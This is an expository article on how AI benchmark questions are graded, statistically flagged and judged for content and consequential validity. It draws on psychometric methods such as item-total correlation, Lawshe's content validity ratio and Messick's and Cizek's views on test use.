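# Content validity and consequential validity of AI benchmark questions

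## How benchmark questions are written, graded and flagged

An AI benchmark is a set of questions or tasks that evaluators give to many AI models, and a rule for scoring the answers. Most benchmarks for language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, give each model a single score, usually the share of questions it answered correctly. Leaderboards rank models by these scores, and companies quote them when they release a model. Buyers use them to choose products, and safety teams use them to judge whether a system is fit to deploy. But many of the questions are faulty. Some have a wrong answer in the official key, some can be read in two ways, and some are scored by software that rejects good answers.

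Educational testers have long had to deal with bad exam questions, and AI researchers have begun to borrow their methods. Statistics computed from models' scores can flag questions with unusual score patterns, but they cannot establish whether a question is correct and belongs in the test (content validity) or whether using it does good or harm (consequential validity).

### The parts of a question

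Testers call a single question or task an item. An item in an AI benchmark has a wording, an answer key (the answer that counts as correct) and a grader (the program, model or person that decides whether a response matches the key).

GSM8K, a widely used collection of grade-school math problems, asks for the total price in dollars of 20 popsicles at $0.25 each and four ice cream bars at $0.50 each. The answer key is 7. HELM, a Stanford project that runs many models on the same benchmarks and publishes the results, graded responses with a program that compared the last number in each response with the key. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) reports that the program marked "$7" right and "$7.00" wrong, so models lost the point if they followed the question's own price notation.

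This item's wording is clear and its answer key is correct, so a reviewer who read only those two parts would approve it. Finding the fault requires looking at the models' responses and how the grader scored them, so grading faults take more work to find than the other kinds.

Faults in the other two parts are easier to see. In another GSM8K item, four girls raise money for a carnival. The key gives their total as 2,280 dollars, but the correct total is 2,180, because the key's author added 400 instead of 300. In a third item, Ezra read twice as many books as Ahmed in an hour. Ezra read 300, then decided to read 150 more, and the question is how many the two have read altogether. The key's answer, 675, is correct if Ahmed kept reading too. If he stopped, the answer is 600, and the wording doesn't make clear which happened.

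Grading methods differ a good deal between benchmarks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on measuring AI, lists 84 benchmarks with their scoring methods. MMLU-Pro has 12,257 multiple-choice questions, and its grader checks only whether the model picked the right option. In SWE-bench Verified, models repair real software, and a repair counts as correct if it passes a suite of tests. Other benchmarks use a second language model as the judge. In safety benchmarks, the correct response is often a refusal.

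### From answers to a claim about ability

The grader's results form a table called a response matrix. Each row is a model, each column is an item, and in the simplest case each cell holds a 1 for a right answer or a 0 for a wrong one. The sum of a row is that model's total score.

Few people care about the particular items in the table. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, another chapter of the same textbook, gives the example of a model that answers 430 of 500 questions correctly. Readers take this to mean the model has strong reasoning ability. Reasoning ability is a construct, which is a general property that nobody can observe directly and testers try to measure through items whose answers depend on it. Clinical knowledge, coding skill and the tendency to refuse dangerous requests are constructs too.

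Validity is the extent to which a score justifies conclusions about the construct it is meant to measure. The textbook distinguishes two accounts. In the causal account of the psychometrician Denny Borsboom, a test is valid for a construct if the construct exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. This standard is clear, but causes can't be read directly from scores. In practice, testers therefore follow the psychologist Samuel Messick and ask how far evidence and theory support the intended interpretation of the scores. In his view, validity is a property of the interpretation, so the same test can be valid for one claim and invalid for another.

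Stable scores do not show that a benchmark is valid. Suppose someone builds a coding benchmark from a popular tutorial website, and the top-scoring models are those trained on it. The rankings barely change between runs and the benchmark passes every internal check, yet the scores reflect memory of particular solutions. The popsicle item has a smaller version of this problem, since part of the difference between models on it comes from how they write prices.

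Testing organisations try to prevent such problems before a test goes into use. *Position: Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a 2014 consensus guideline, combines two checks. Reviewers read the items, and developers then try them out on a representative sample of test takers to see whether they work as intended. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* adapts this procedure to AI. Before writing any items, developers should write down what the benchmark is and is not meant to measure, then list the topics and difficulty levels it should cover. Once the items are written, developers should pilot them on a sample of models and revise or replace those with poor statistics.

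Developers often assemble benchmarks from existing exams and datasets because the material is readily available, or generate questions in bulk, and they rarely revise the benchmarks after release. Checking questions by hand also takes a lot of work. MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark that preceded MMLU-Pro, has about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, from chemistry to philosophy, so researchers want a quick, easy way to decide which questions to read first.

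### Finding suspicious questions in the scores

School and university testing offices already use a technique called item analysis. The University of Washington's *Understanding Item Analyses* describes it as using students' responses to individual questions to assess the quality of those questions and of the test. Truong and colleagues apply the idea to AI, with language models in place of students.

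They start from a habit of the field. Researchers report a model's average score and treat it as a summary of the model's ability. Suppose this is strictly right, so that once we know a model answered 70 of 100 items correctly, learning which 70 tells us nothing more about its ability. In statistical terms, the total is then a sufficient statistic. Suppose also that a model's answers to different items are independent of one another once its ability is fixed. Together these assumptions imply that a single ability lies behind the scores, and that they follow a formula known as the Rasch model:

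chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

Here θ is the AI model's ability and z is the item's difficulty. The chance of a correct answer is one half when the two are equal, and it approaches 1 as ability rises further above difficulty.

Because the chance of success on every item rises with the same θ, scores on any two items should have a correlation of zero or more across a population of AI models. This prediction is testable, and it implies that each item should correlate positively with the total, because an item's covariance with the total is its own variance plus its covariances with all the other items. Both predictions depend only on the chance of success rising with θ, not on the exact formula, so they also hold in looser statistical models where some items separate strong from weak test takers more sharply than others.

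In a made-up example of a violation, six models, ordered from weakest (A) to strongest (F), answer six questions. The first five questions show no violation. On the sixth, the three weakest models are right and the three strongest are wrong.

| Model | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
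| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| F | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Correlation with total | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.69 | −0.77 | |

Q6 correlates negatively with the total and with each of the other five questions. Its correlation with the total of those five is even lower, at −0.88. One possible explanation is a wrong answer key that matches a common mistake, which the weaker models make and the stronger ones don't. Another is a grader like the one in the popsicle case, if the stronger models tend to write "$7.00" and the weaker ones "$7". The table would look the same in either case, so someone has to read the question to find the cause.

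Truong and colleagues compute three statistics of this kind for every item. The first is the correlation between the item and the total score, as in the table. The second, the scalability coefficient, compares the sum of the item's covariances with all the other items to the sum expected by chance. The third is the average tetrachoric correlation. A tetrachoric correlation estimates how strongly hidden, continuous performances on two items are correlated, where an answer is right if the performance clears a threshold. It requires these performances to follow a joint normal distribution, an assumption researchers seldom check.

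The method ranks questions from most to least suspicious, and experts read from the top. For their main study, Truong and colleagues used the tetrachoric statistic to choose 50 questions from each of nine benchmarks. They also tried using a language model to review questions before the experts did.

### Precision and recall

Two measures describe how well a flagging method works. Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly faulty. Recall, which Truong and colleagues call sensitivity, is the share of all faulty items that the method flags. If experts read 50 flagged questions and confirm faults in 42, precision is 84 percent, the highest in the study for any of the nine benchmarks. For comparison, Vendrow and colleagues labelled 88 of 997 questions as faulty in an earlier revision of GSM8K, so 50 questions drawn at random would include four or five of them on average.

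A review can have high precision but modest recall. A reviewer who reads only 50 GSM8K questions will find at most 50 of those 88, or 57 percent, even if every flag is correct. Recall is also harder to measure, because someone first has to find all the faulty items. The GSM8K labels are incomplete because they cover ambiguous questions and wrong keys but not grading faults. The expert who reviewed GSM8K for Truong and colleagues also found 16 invalid questions that the earlier revision had missed. Flagging a grading fault like the one in the popsicle question would count as a false alarm under these labels.

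Truong and colleagues used these labels to compare methods. Their three statistics flagged more of the 88 faulty questions than two simpler baselines, one of which was the variation in models' answers. None of the three flagged all 88, and each flagged a somewhat different set.

Later work has made the ranking step less dependent on a particular formula. In *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026) measure the most variation in scores on one item that an increasing function of scores on another can explain, and whether the relation runs in the expected direction. They score each method by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen bad item above a randomly chosen good one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Their statistic reached 0.91 on high-school math questions, 0.87 on GSM8K and 0.86 on five MMLU subjects. Plain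 correlation between items did about as well, at 0.89, 0.87 and 0.87, so most of the useful signal seems to come from comparing items with each other, not from the choice of statistic.

### What the method takes for granted

The method needs many varied models. If six models answered by coin flip, the exact pattern of Q6 would appear about once in 64 items, or about 16 times in a benchmark of 1,000. Exams for people often have thousands of test takers, but AI benchmarks usually have fewer than 100 models. Many of these share similar training data and designs, so there are fewer independent test takers than models. When Truong and colleagues repeated the GSM8K analysis with different sets of models, precision among the top 50 items rose with the number of models and the number of organisations behind them. They recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, including large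 models, and a fresh set every quarter. Two of their own nine benchmarks had fewer models than this, with 40 for ThaiExam, a set of Thai-language exam questions, and 41 for the safety benchmark AIR-Bench.

The other big assumption is that a single ability lies behind the scores. An item may also draw on a second skill, such as reading Thai in a test that otherwise measures math. Truong and colleagues show that if models that are good at math also tend to be good at Thai, and both skills only help, the correlations stay positive. They may still be low enough to put a sound item near the top of the reading list. If the models strongest in math are weaker in Thai, a sound Thai question can correlate negatively with the math questions, just as a question with a wrong answer key can.

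For its textbook, Stanford AIMS Lab planted eight defective items, four with reversed keys and four with random answers, in a simulated benchmark that obeyed the Rasch model. Ranking items by their correlation with the rest of the test identified all eight. But the simulation was designed to involve only one ability. In real data, a low correlation can mark a different skill, so the lab advises against deleting flagged items without inspecting them. Automatic deletion would also narrow the test, since it would tend to remove whichever skill had the fewest questions.

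Whether a single ability is enough to explain results depends on the benchmark. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) analyzes 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult expert-written questions, and finds that a single general factor dominates the results. Subject labels explained only 3.5 percent of the variance in the main patterns of response. The sample of 29 models was too small for a stricter test. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar result across 156 models, with one factor accounting for 75 percent of the variance in scores on ten benchmarks. However, that analysis compared whole benchmarks and provides little evidence about the questions within any one of them.

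In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed the results of 81 AI models on 398 items from HarmBench, a safety benchmark made up of requests for harmful help, where a refusal counts as a pass. They hid a fifth of the results and tested how well various statistical models could predict them. The best statistical model with one ability had a prediction error of 0.322, compared with 0.258 for one with separate abilities for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario and requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

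Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks with the same stated aim often rank models quite differently. They also caution that when a benchmark's items do not seem to measure the same thing, this is a reason to look more closely, not proof that the benchmark is invalid. On this evidence, the assumption that items measure the same thing is safer for tests of knowledge and math than for tests of safety, and among the nine benchmarks in the original study it is most doubtful for AIR-Bench. For benchmarks that mix topics, Hardy and colleagues suggest computing the statistics separately within each topic.

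Some faults can't be detected from the correlations between questions, even when a single ability explains the scores well. If an incorrect answer key causes every model to fail a question, the scores on it don't vary, so there is no correlation to compute. A general-knowledge question included by mistake in a test of clinical knowledge could correlate well with the other questions, because models that do better on medical questions tend to do better on other subjects too, so it would probably never be flagged for review.

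The criterion of validity that researchers choose affects which questions they flag. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their own method doesn't address content validity or consequential validity. They propose having subject experts or language models review the questions for content validity, and measuring how flagged questions affect downstream tasks to assess consequential validity.

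## What it means for a single question to be content-valid

Before reviewing a flagged question, an expert needs to know what counts as a fault. An incorrect answer key is one fault, and irrelevance to the test's subject is another. A question about the history of medicine, for example, is out of place in a test of clinical knowledge even if its key is correct. A test can also leave out half of its subject even when every question in it is correct and relevant.

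Testers discuss these problems under the term "content validity", which became standard in the 1950s. In the first half of the twentieth century, they mostly treated validity as a statistic. According to *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*, they judged a test by how well its scores predicted some other measure. Sireci and Faulkner-Bond (2014), in *Validity evidence based on test content*, define content validity as the degree to which a test's content fits the test's purpose. They use Sireci's 1998 framework, which has four criteria: the developers defined the subject clearly, the items are relevant to it, the items together represent it, and the process of writing and checking the items was sound.

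### Correctness, relevance and representation

An item is correct and answerable if its wording leads a knowledgeable reader to the answer in the key, and the grader accepts that answer however the reader writes it. A reviewer can usually judge this without knowing what the benchmark is for. For example, the key to the GSM8K question about the carnival is 2,280, but the correct answer is 2,180, which would be an error in any test.

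An item is relevant if it belongs to the content domain, which is the body of knowledge and tasks that the items should sample. A reviewer can judge relevance one item at a time, but needs a description of the domain to do so. Relevance is separate from correctness. The carnival question is relevant to grade-school math because it requires children to add several amounts, but its answer key is wrong. "Who discovered penicillin?" has a well-known answer, but it isn't relevant to treating patients, because a doctor can treat them without knowing it.

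Messick argues in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that a test's tasks must be relevant to the domain and must also cover all its important parts. He suggests judging importance by what people in the field actually do, or by what separates experts from everyone else. No single question can be representative in this sense, just as no single voter can be a representative sample of the electorate. Strictly speaking, then, a question on its own can meet only the relevance requirement.

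Fitzpatrick, in *The Meaning of Content Validity* (1983), reports that some testers argue a flawed item cannot adequately represent any domain, however relevant its topic. Similarly, the psychologist Robert Ebel argued that answers to ambiguous questions on reading tests partly reflect skill at deciphering questions. The GSM8K question about Ezra and Ahmed has this problem. A model that answers 600 may be just as good at arithmetic as one that answers 675, and differ only in its guess about what the question's author meant.

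### Relevance depends on the claim

Messick describes two ways a test can fail to match its construct. Construct under-representation means the test misses important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means something other than the construct systematically affects the scores. He expects every test to have both problems to some extent.

The irrelevant factor can make an item too hard or too easy. Messick's example of irrelevant difficulty is a test of subject knowledge that requires advanced reading skills. The popsicle question has the same fault, since models that write "$7.00" lose a point for their notation. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 AI benchmarks and found that 21.1 percent require answers in a particular structured format, such as JSON, which can be a challenge in itself. Irrelevant easiness arises when a test taker already knows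 the passage in a reading test, or when the layout gives a clue. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that many language models favour certain positions in a multiple-choice list. A model that tends to pick option A gains points whenever A is the correct answer.

Whether a factor is irrelevant depends on how the developers define the construct. Messick gives the example of skill in communicating mathematical ideas. This skill could count as contamination in a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of "mathematical power", a broader goal that American mathematics teachers had adopted. An item that is partly off-topic in a test of mathematical knowledge would therefore be fully on-topic in a test of mathematical power, even with the same wording and key.

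Content validity also depends on the claim that people make from a score. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, consider an AI system that does well on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. They find it reasonable to conclude that the system would also do well on linear algebra questions from a textbook, because olympiad problems draw on similar techniques. The claim that it has reached the level of a human expert in mathematical reasoning needs much more evidence, because human reasoning also involves common sense and adapting to new situations, which the problems hardly test. The problems are equally correct in both cases, but they cover far less of what the second claim is about.

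Reviewing items one by one will not reveal this kind of gap. Stanford AIMS Lab describes a "reasoning" benchmark made up only of arithmetic word problems. Each problem requires some reasoning, so a reviewer could approve every one, and the benchmark would still contain no causal, spatial or analogical reasoning. Bean and colleagues give a subtler example. AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A benchmark that reuses these problems has the same limitation, and its scores are weak evidence of how well a model calculates with larger numbers.

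### Removing faulty questions can unbalance a test

Test developers track coverage with a blueprint, a table of the topics in the domain and the share of items each should get. Many blueprints also divide items by the kind of thinking they require, such as recalling a fact or applying it. According to Sireci and Faulkner-Bond, developers of school tests usually take these categories from the curriculum, and developers of professional licensing exams take them from studies of what people do on the job.

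Sireci and Faulkner-Bond also describe a way to check a finished test against its blueprint. Experts read each question and assign it to a topic and a level of thinking, and the developers compare these assignments with their own. If the experts classify many of the "analysis" questions as recall, the test is less demanding than its blueprint requires, even if every question is correct.

A blueprint also shows how deleting bad questions affects a benchmark. In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 clinical knowledge questions, reviewers find faults in 20. The faults are concentrated in drug dosing, where one wrong unit or misplaced decimal point is enough to make the answer key wrong.

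| Topic | Share in blueprint | Questions written | Faulty | Left after deletion | Share after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 40% | 40 | 4 | 36 | 45% |
| Treatment | 30% | 30 | 3 | 27 | 34% |
| Drug dosing | 20% | 20 | 12 | 8 | 10% |
| Consent and communication | 10% | 10 | 1 | 9 | 11% |
| Total | 100% | 100 | 20 | 80 | 100% |

Every remaining question is sound, but the share of questions on drug dosing has fallen by half, which can change which model scores higher. Suppose model A gets 90 percent of sound questions right in every topic except dosing, where it gets 50 percent, while model B gets 84 percent in every topic. With the blueprint's topic shares, A would score 82 percent and B would score 84. On the 80 remaining questions, A scores 86 percent and B still scores 84, so the deletions have moved A into first place despite its dangerous weakness in dosing.

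The best fix is to correct the faulty questions or write new ones on the same topics. Developers can also weight each topic by its share in the blueprint, which restores the intended balance without new questions. But the eight dosing questions would then make up 20 percent of the score, or 2.5 points each, compared with about 1.1 points for a diagnosis question, so a lucky guess on dosing would raise the score more than twice as much.

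### How often benchmark authors define their domain

Judging whether a question is content-valid requires a written definition of what the benchmark is meant to cover. To check how often benchmarks have one, Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences held between 2018 and 2024 for new language model benchmarks. Keywords and a first screening by a language model cut the list to 522 articles. Twenty-nine experts then selected 445 of these and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

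The experts found that 78.2 percent of the articles define what they measure. They judged 52.2 percent of those definitions to be widely agreed and 47.8 percent to be contested, including that of "harmlessness", a common target of safety benchmarks. So only about 41 percent of the benchmarks have a widely agreed definition. About 22 percent have no definition, and a reviewer judging relevance has to guess the domain from the benchmark's title and questions.

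A definition can also state what "reasoning" means without listing the types of reasoning or how many questions each should get. How authors select questions is a better guide to representation. In the review, 55.2 percent of benchmarks used at least some targeted sampling, which means mapping out the range of possible tasks and deliberately choosing items from it. Only 17.1 percent drew any items at random from a defined range. Some benchmarks relied on whatever data was easy to obtain, 12.3 percent entirely and 27.0 percent in part. Just over half of the articles (53.4 percent) offered any evidence that the benchmark measures what it claims to measure.

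These percentages depend on the experts' judgment. When two experts coded the same 46 articles, their average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is moderate, so small differences between the percentages don't mean much. But the broad finding that many benchmarks lack an agreed definition of what they measure would hold even if the experts disagreed considerably.

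### Good statistics and good content

Once the content domain is defined, a reviewer can compare an item's statistics with its content. The two often agree, but not always, and the four possible combinations call for different responses. The examples in this table could all come from the same test of clinical knowledge.

| | Sound content | Faulty content |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal statistics** | A question on the first drug to give in a severe allergic reaction. Stronger models get it right more often. | "Who discovered penicillin?" Stronger models get it right more often, but it tests history. |
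| **Suspicious statistics** | A question on whether a confused patient can consent to surgery. The models that know the most medical facts are not the best at it. | A dosing question whose key has a misplaced decimal point. Stronger models work out the right dose and lose the point. |

Statistical flagging works well for the dosing question. It puts the question near the top of the reading list, and an expert who redoes the calculation finds the mistake. It also correctly leaves the allergy question off the list.

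The penicillin question also stays off the list, and collecting results from more models won't change that. Studies of flagging methods rarely measure this kind of miss. The labels of faulty questions in GSM8K, for example, don't cover irrelevant ones, so recall measured against them doesn't show how many irrelevant questions a statistic fails to flag. Someone has to read the unflagged questions, or at least a random sample, to find them.

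The consent question poses the opposite danger, that a developer will delete it because of its statistics. Deleting it would make the benchmark worse, because the blueprint above has only ten questions on consent and communication. A careful reviewer would keep it and might ask for more like it.

### Turning expert ratings into numbers

Experts often disagree about relevance, so testers have devised formulas that combine their ratings into a single figure. The best known comes from Charles Lawshe, an industrial psychologist. He published it in 1975, when American civil rights law was forcing employers to show that their hiring tests related to the job. Each member of a panel rates an item as "essential", "useful, but not essential" or "not necessary". The content validity ratio is then

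CVR = (nₑ − N/2) / (N/2)

where N is the number of experts and nₑ is the number who chose "essential". The ratio is 1 if everyone chose it, 0 if exactly half did and −1 if nobody did. If 8 of 10 experts call an item essential, the ratio is (8 − 5)/5 = 0.6.

Lawshe also published a table of minimum values for the ratio, meant to rule out agreement by luck. For ten experts the minimum is 0.62, so this item just fails. If each expert tossed a coin to decide whether to call an item essential, eight or more of the ten would call it essential 5.5 percent of the time, slightly above the usual limit of 5 percent. Nine or more would do so 1.1 percent of the time. With ten experts the ratio can only move in steps of 0.2, so a cut-off of 0.62 means that at least nine of the ten must call the item essential.

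Lawshe's colleague Lowell Schipper had calculated the table, and neither man explained how. Larger panels generally need a smaller majority, but the table's cut-off rises from 0.75 for eight experts to 0.78 for nine. Wilson, Pan and Schumsky (2012) suspected an error and produced a new table in *Recalculation of the Critical Values for Lawshe's Content Validity Ratio*, using a smooth bell curve to approximate the coin-toss probabilities. Their cut-off for ten experts is 0.52, which our item would pass. They got Lawshe's 0.62 only with a stricter, two-sided test, and concluded that he had probably mislabelled his table.

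Ayre and Scally (2014), in *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio*, rejected this conclusion. Wilson and colleagues had left out the small adjustment needed when a smooth curve approximates whole numbers of people. With the adjustment, the one-sided test gives 0.62 for ten experts, as Lawshe reported. Ayre and Scally also reproduced the rest of his table, apart from a difference of 0.01 for panels of thirteen. The rise between eight and nine experts is real, because the smallest sufficient majorities are seven of eight (87.5 percent) and eight of nine (88.9 percent). Ayre and Scally's own table uses exact probabilities and gives 0.80 for ten experts, which again means nine votes. Their table is preferable because anyone can check it by counting the possible outcomes of coin tosses.

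The coin toss is a debatable model of chance because Lawshe's experts had three options. If they picked among the three at random, eight or more of ten would choose "essential" only 0.3 percent of the time, so an item with eight "essential" ratings would pass easily.

Researchers in nursing and health more often use the content validity index, which Mary Lynn set out in 1986. Experts rate the relevance of an item from 1 to 4, and the item-level index (I-CVI) is the share who give it a 3 or a 4. If eight of ten do so, the index is 0.80. This is easy to understand but makes no allowance for lucky agreement, and *Is the CVI an acceptable indicator of content validity?* proposes a correction based on kappa, a common measure of agreement beyond chance:

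k = (I-CVI − p) / (1 − p)

Here p is the probability that exactly this number of experts would approve the item if each decided by tossing a coin. For eight of ten, p is 0.044 and k is 0.79. The review concludes that an uncorrected index of 0.78 or more is good evidence of content validity for panels of three or more. However, the correction is lenient for weak items. If only five of ten experts approve, the average result of coin tossing, k is still 0.34 rather than zero.

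Both measures reduce each rating to a yes or no. Aiken's V, introduced by the psychologist Lewis Aiken in 1980, uses the full scale:

V = (sum of each rating minus the lowest possible rating) / (n × (c − 1))

where n is the number of experts and c is the number of points on the scale. Suppose that on a four-point scale, five experts give an item a 4, three give it a 3 and two give it a 2. Then V is 23/30, or 0.77. If eight experts give it a 3 and two give it a 1, V falls to 0.53, because the support is lukewarm and the opposition is strong. The item-level index is 0.80 both times.

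Sireci and Faulkner-Bond mention an even simpler rule from the education researcher James Popham, who accepted an item if seven of ten experts agreed that it matched its objective. Whether an item with eight votes out of ten is accepted therefore depends on the rule.

| Rule | Item's value | Minimum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawshe's table | 0.60 | 0.62 | Fails |
| Wilson and colleagues, one-sided | 0.60 | 0.52 | Passes |
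| Ayre and Scally | 0.60 | 0.80 | Fails |
| Item-level content validity index | 0.80 | 0.78 | Passes |
| Popham's rule | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | Passes |

Part of the disagreement comes from what experts are asked to rate. "Essential" is a demanding standard that suits judging whether a worker needs a skill. Hardly any single question in a benchmark of thousands is essential, since another on the same topic could replace it. Rating relevance makes more sense, and a published figure means little without the wording of the rating scale and the size of the panel.

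These formulas measure experts' opinions about relevance, not whether the answer key is correct. Ten experts could agree that the skill in the carnival question is essential to grade-school math, giving the question a perfect ratio of 1, without anyone noticing the mistake in the sum. It also makes no sense to settle correctness by a vote. If one expert redoes the addition and gets 2,180, that expert is right, even if the other nine accepted the key.

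The formulas don't measure representation either. Researchers calculate an index for a whole test in one of two ways, and *The content validity index* (2006) found that they don't always say which. One method counts the share of items that every expert approved, and the other averages the share of experts who approved each item. If all ten experts approve five of a test's ten items and nine of them approve each of the other five, the first method gives 0.50 and the second gives 0.95. A clinical test made up of 100 questions about the heart could get a perfect score by both methods, because the score would only mean that each item is relevant.

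Cost is another obstacle. Sireci and Faulkner-Bond recommend at least ten experts, which would mean about 140,000 ratings for the roughly 14,000 questions in MMLU. Language models could rate the questions far more cheaply, but the calculations assume that raters judge independently, and models trained on similar data may well make the same mistakes.

### Does reading the questions tell us anything about the scores?

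Some theorists object to calling any question content-valid. Validity, they argue, concerns the conclusions that people draw from scores, and an expert who reads a test hasn't looked at any scores. Fitzpatrick makes this case by reviewing the definitions of content validity in use at the time, arguing that each one describes either construct validity or something that isn't validity at all. She would replace the term with "content relevance", "content representativeness" and "domain clarity". *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), published jointly by three American professional associations, similarly treats test content as one source of evidence about validity and avoids "content validity" as the name of a separate type.

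Sireci and Faulkner-Bond accept the logic but keep the term "content validity" because practitioners and the public understand it. They regard the dispute as mostly about naming, and they seem to be right about the label. Fitzpatrick's replacement terms correspond closely to relevance, representation and a clear definition of the domain, and she agrees that test developers should check all three.

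But the objection points to a more serious problem, which is that experts can judge a question's content but can't tell from reading it how a model arrives at its answer. Every question in the coding benchmark built from a tutorial website might be correct, relevant and part of a balanced set, and the top models could still be repeating solutions from their training data. For human test takers, Messick recommends gathering direct evidence of how they solve the problems, for instance by asking them to think aloud or timing their responses. For AI models, Bean and colleagues suggest including reworded versions of the same question. A model that solves only the original version probably hasn't shown the ability the experts had in mind.

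Content review is therefore better at ruling out an interpretation of a score than at establishing one. If the answer key is wrong, a model gets credit for a wrong answer, and studying the model's reasoning won't change that. Gaps in coverage also limit what a score can support. Fitzpatrick gives the example of an algebra test that covers linear algebra and logarithms but not trigonometry. Experts can see the omission without looking at any students' answers, and it gives them good reason to doubt that the total score reflects skill in elementary algebra as a whole.

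## Whether the consequences of a question bear on its validity

A question with a wrong answer key is faulty, but the fault may not matter to anyone. If every model loses the same point, the ranking stays the same, and buyers who rely on it choose the same product. A sound question can also lead to harm, for example if developers train their models on it and buyers mistake the resulting score for general skill. Testers discuss these effects as "consequential validity", the degree to which the effects of interpreting and using scores support that use, but they disagree about whether it is a form of validity.

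### The case for counting consequences

The idea that consequences bear on validity comes mainly from Messick. In *Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment* (1979), he argued that whether a test measures well is a scientific question and whether to use it is an ethical one. Two years later, in *Evidence and Ethics in the Evaluation of Tests*, he treated both questions as part of validity. By 1995, he was defining validity as a summary of both the evidence for an interpretation and the actual and potential consequences of acting on it.

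Messick's argument starts from why people give tests. A college gives a placement test to get students into the right course, so judging how well the test works requires looking at what happens to the students. He points out that testers had been asking about this "functional worth" since the 1940s without including it in their theory. He also argues that the names of constructs already carry values, since words like "competence" and "intelligence" imply judgments about what is worth having. In AI, anyone who reads HarmBench scores as a measure of safety has accepted that refusing is the right response to its requests.

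Lorrie Shepard, an education researcher, takes the same side. A school that uses a test to place children in special education is claiming that the placement will help them, so she counts evidence on whether it does as part of validating the test's use.

Messick treated consequences as one of six aspects of construct validity, his name for the whole body of evidence about what scores mean. People often credit him with inventing a separate type of validity called "consequential validity", but he did not want one. He also did not think that harm alone makes a test invalid. Suppose a hiring test measures typing speed accurately, and slow typists lose out on jobs. In Messick's view, the harm to them is a matter of social policy. It would count against the test's validity only if the low scores came from construct under-representation or construct-irrelevant variance, for example because the test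 used a keyboard layout that some applicants had never seen.

Developers can't foresee every use of a test. Smolkowski notes in *Social Consequences of Educational Measures* that developers validate a test for specific purposes, and that people who put it to a new use share the responsibility for validating that use. A hospital that picks a chatbot by its score on medical exam questions is putting those questions to a new use, so it shares that responsibility.

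### The case for treating use as a separate question

Critics of Messick agree that the effects of testing matter, but object to calling them validity. James Popham, the education researcher behind the seven-out-of-ten rule, argued this in 1997, and William Mehrens made a similar argument the same year. Cizek's *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* quotes Mehrens's example of a man with a high reading on a PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer. Whether the reading accurately indicates cancer is a separate question from how the treatment affects him.

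Cizek proposes that testers ask separately what the scores mean and whether to use them for a given purpose. For a high-school biology exam, the first question is whether the scores reflect mastery of the biology curriculum. The second is whether the school should withhold diplomas from students who fail. Evidence on either question can't make up for missing evidence on the other. For example, if the diploma rule persuades more students to stay in school, that isn't evidence that the exam matches the curriculum. Cizek adds that nobody has ever produced the single combined judgment that Messick's definition calls for.

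He accepts that consequences occasionally reveal a fault in the test itself. The psychologist Robert Guion described an experiment in which men and women packed golf balls from an assembly line placed very close to them. The women, who had shorter arms on average, packed faster because the men were too cramped to move quickly. The men's higher failure rate showed that arm length was affecting a score meant to reflect packing speed. Similarly, a hospital might find that a chatbot with a top score on a drug-dosing benchmark kept recommending wrong doses. The errors would be a good reason to recheck the benchmark's answer keys, but an expert would still have to find the mistake.

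Borsboom, with Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden, took the strictest position in 2004 with their causal account, which makes validity depend on what causes the scores. How people later use the scores can't change what caused them, so use is not part of this definition of validity, but it can make later scores less valid. If a benchmark becomes popular and developers train on its questions, differences in memorization start to cause differences in scores, and the benchmark becomes less valid even on this account.

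The two sides would treat most individual questions alike. Messick and Cizek would both reject a question with a wrong key, and neither would call an accurate question invalid just because someone made a harmful decision with the scores. The sides disagree mainly about whose job it is to look for harm. If consequences belong to validity, testers haven't finished validating a benchmark until they have studied its effects. Cizek thinks psychometrics is poorly equipped for this and would borrow methods from program evaluation, such as cost-benefit analysis.

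### What the testing standards require

The psychometrician Michael Kane offers a way to work without settling the dispute. In his approach, which he set out most fully in 2013, evaluators write down every claim that leads from a test taker's responses to a proposed use, then check the weakest ones. For a hospital that buys the model with the highest score on a clinical benchmark, the claims might run as follows:

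1. The grader scored the responses correctly.
2. The models would do about as well on other questions of the same kind.
3. Models that do better on such questions also do better with real patients.
4. Buying the top scorer leads to better care than the alternatives.

Consequences enter only at the last step. A researcher who merely reports the scores doesn't need to study them, but the hospital does.

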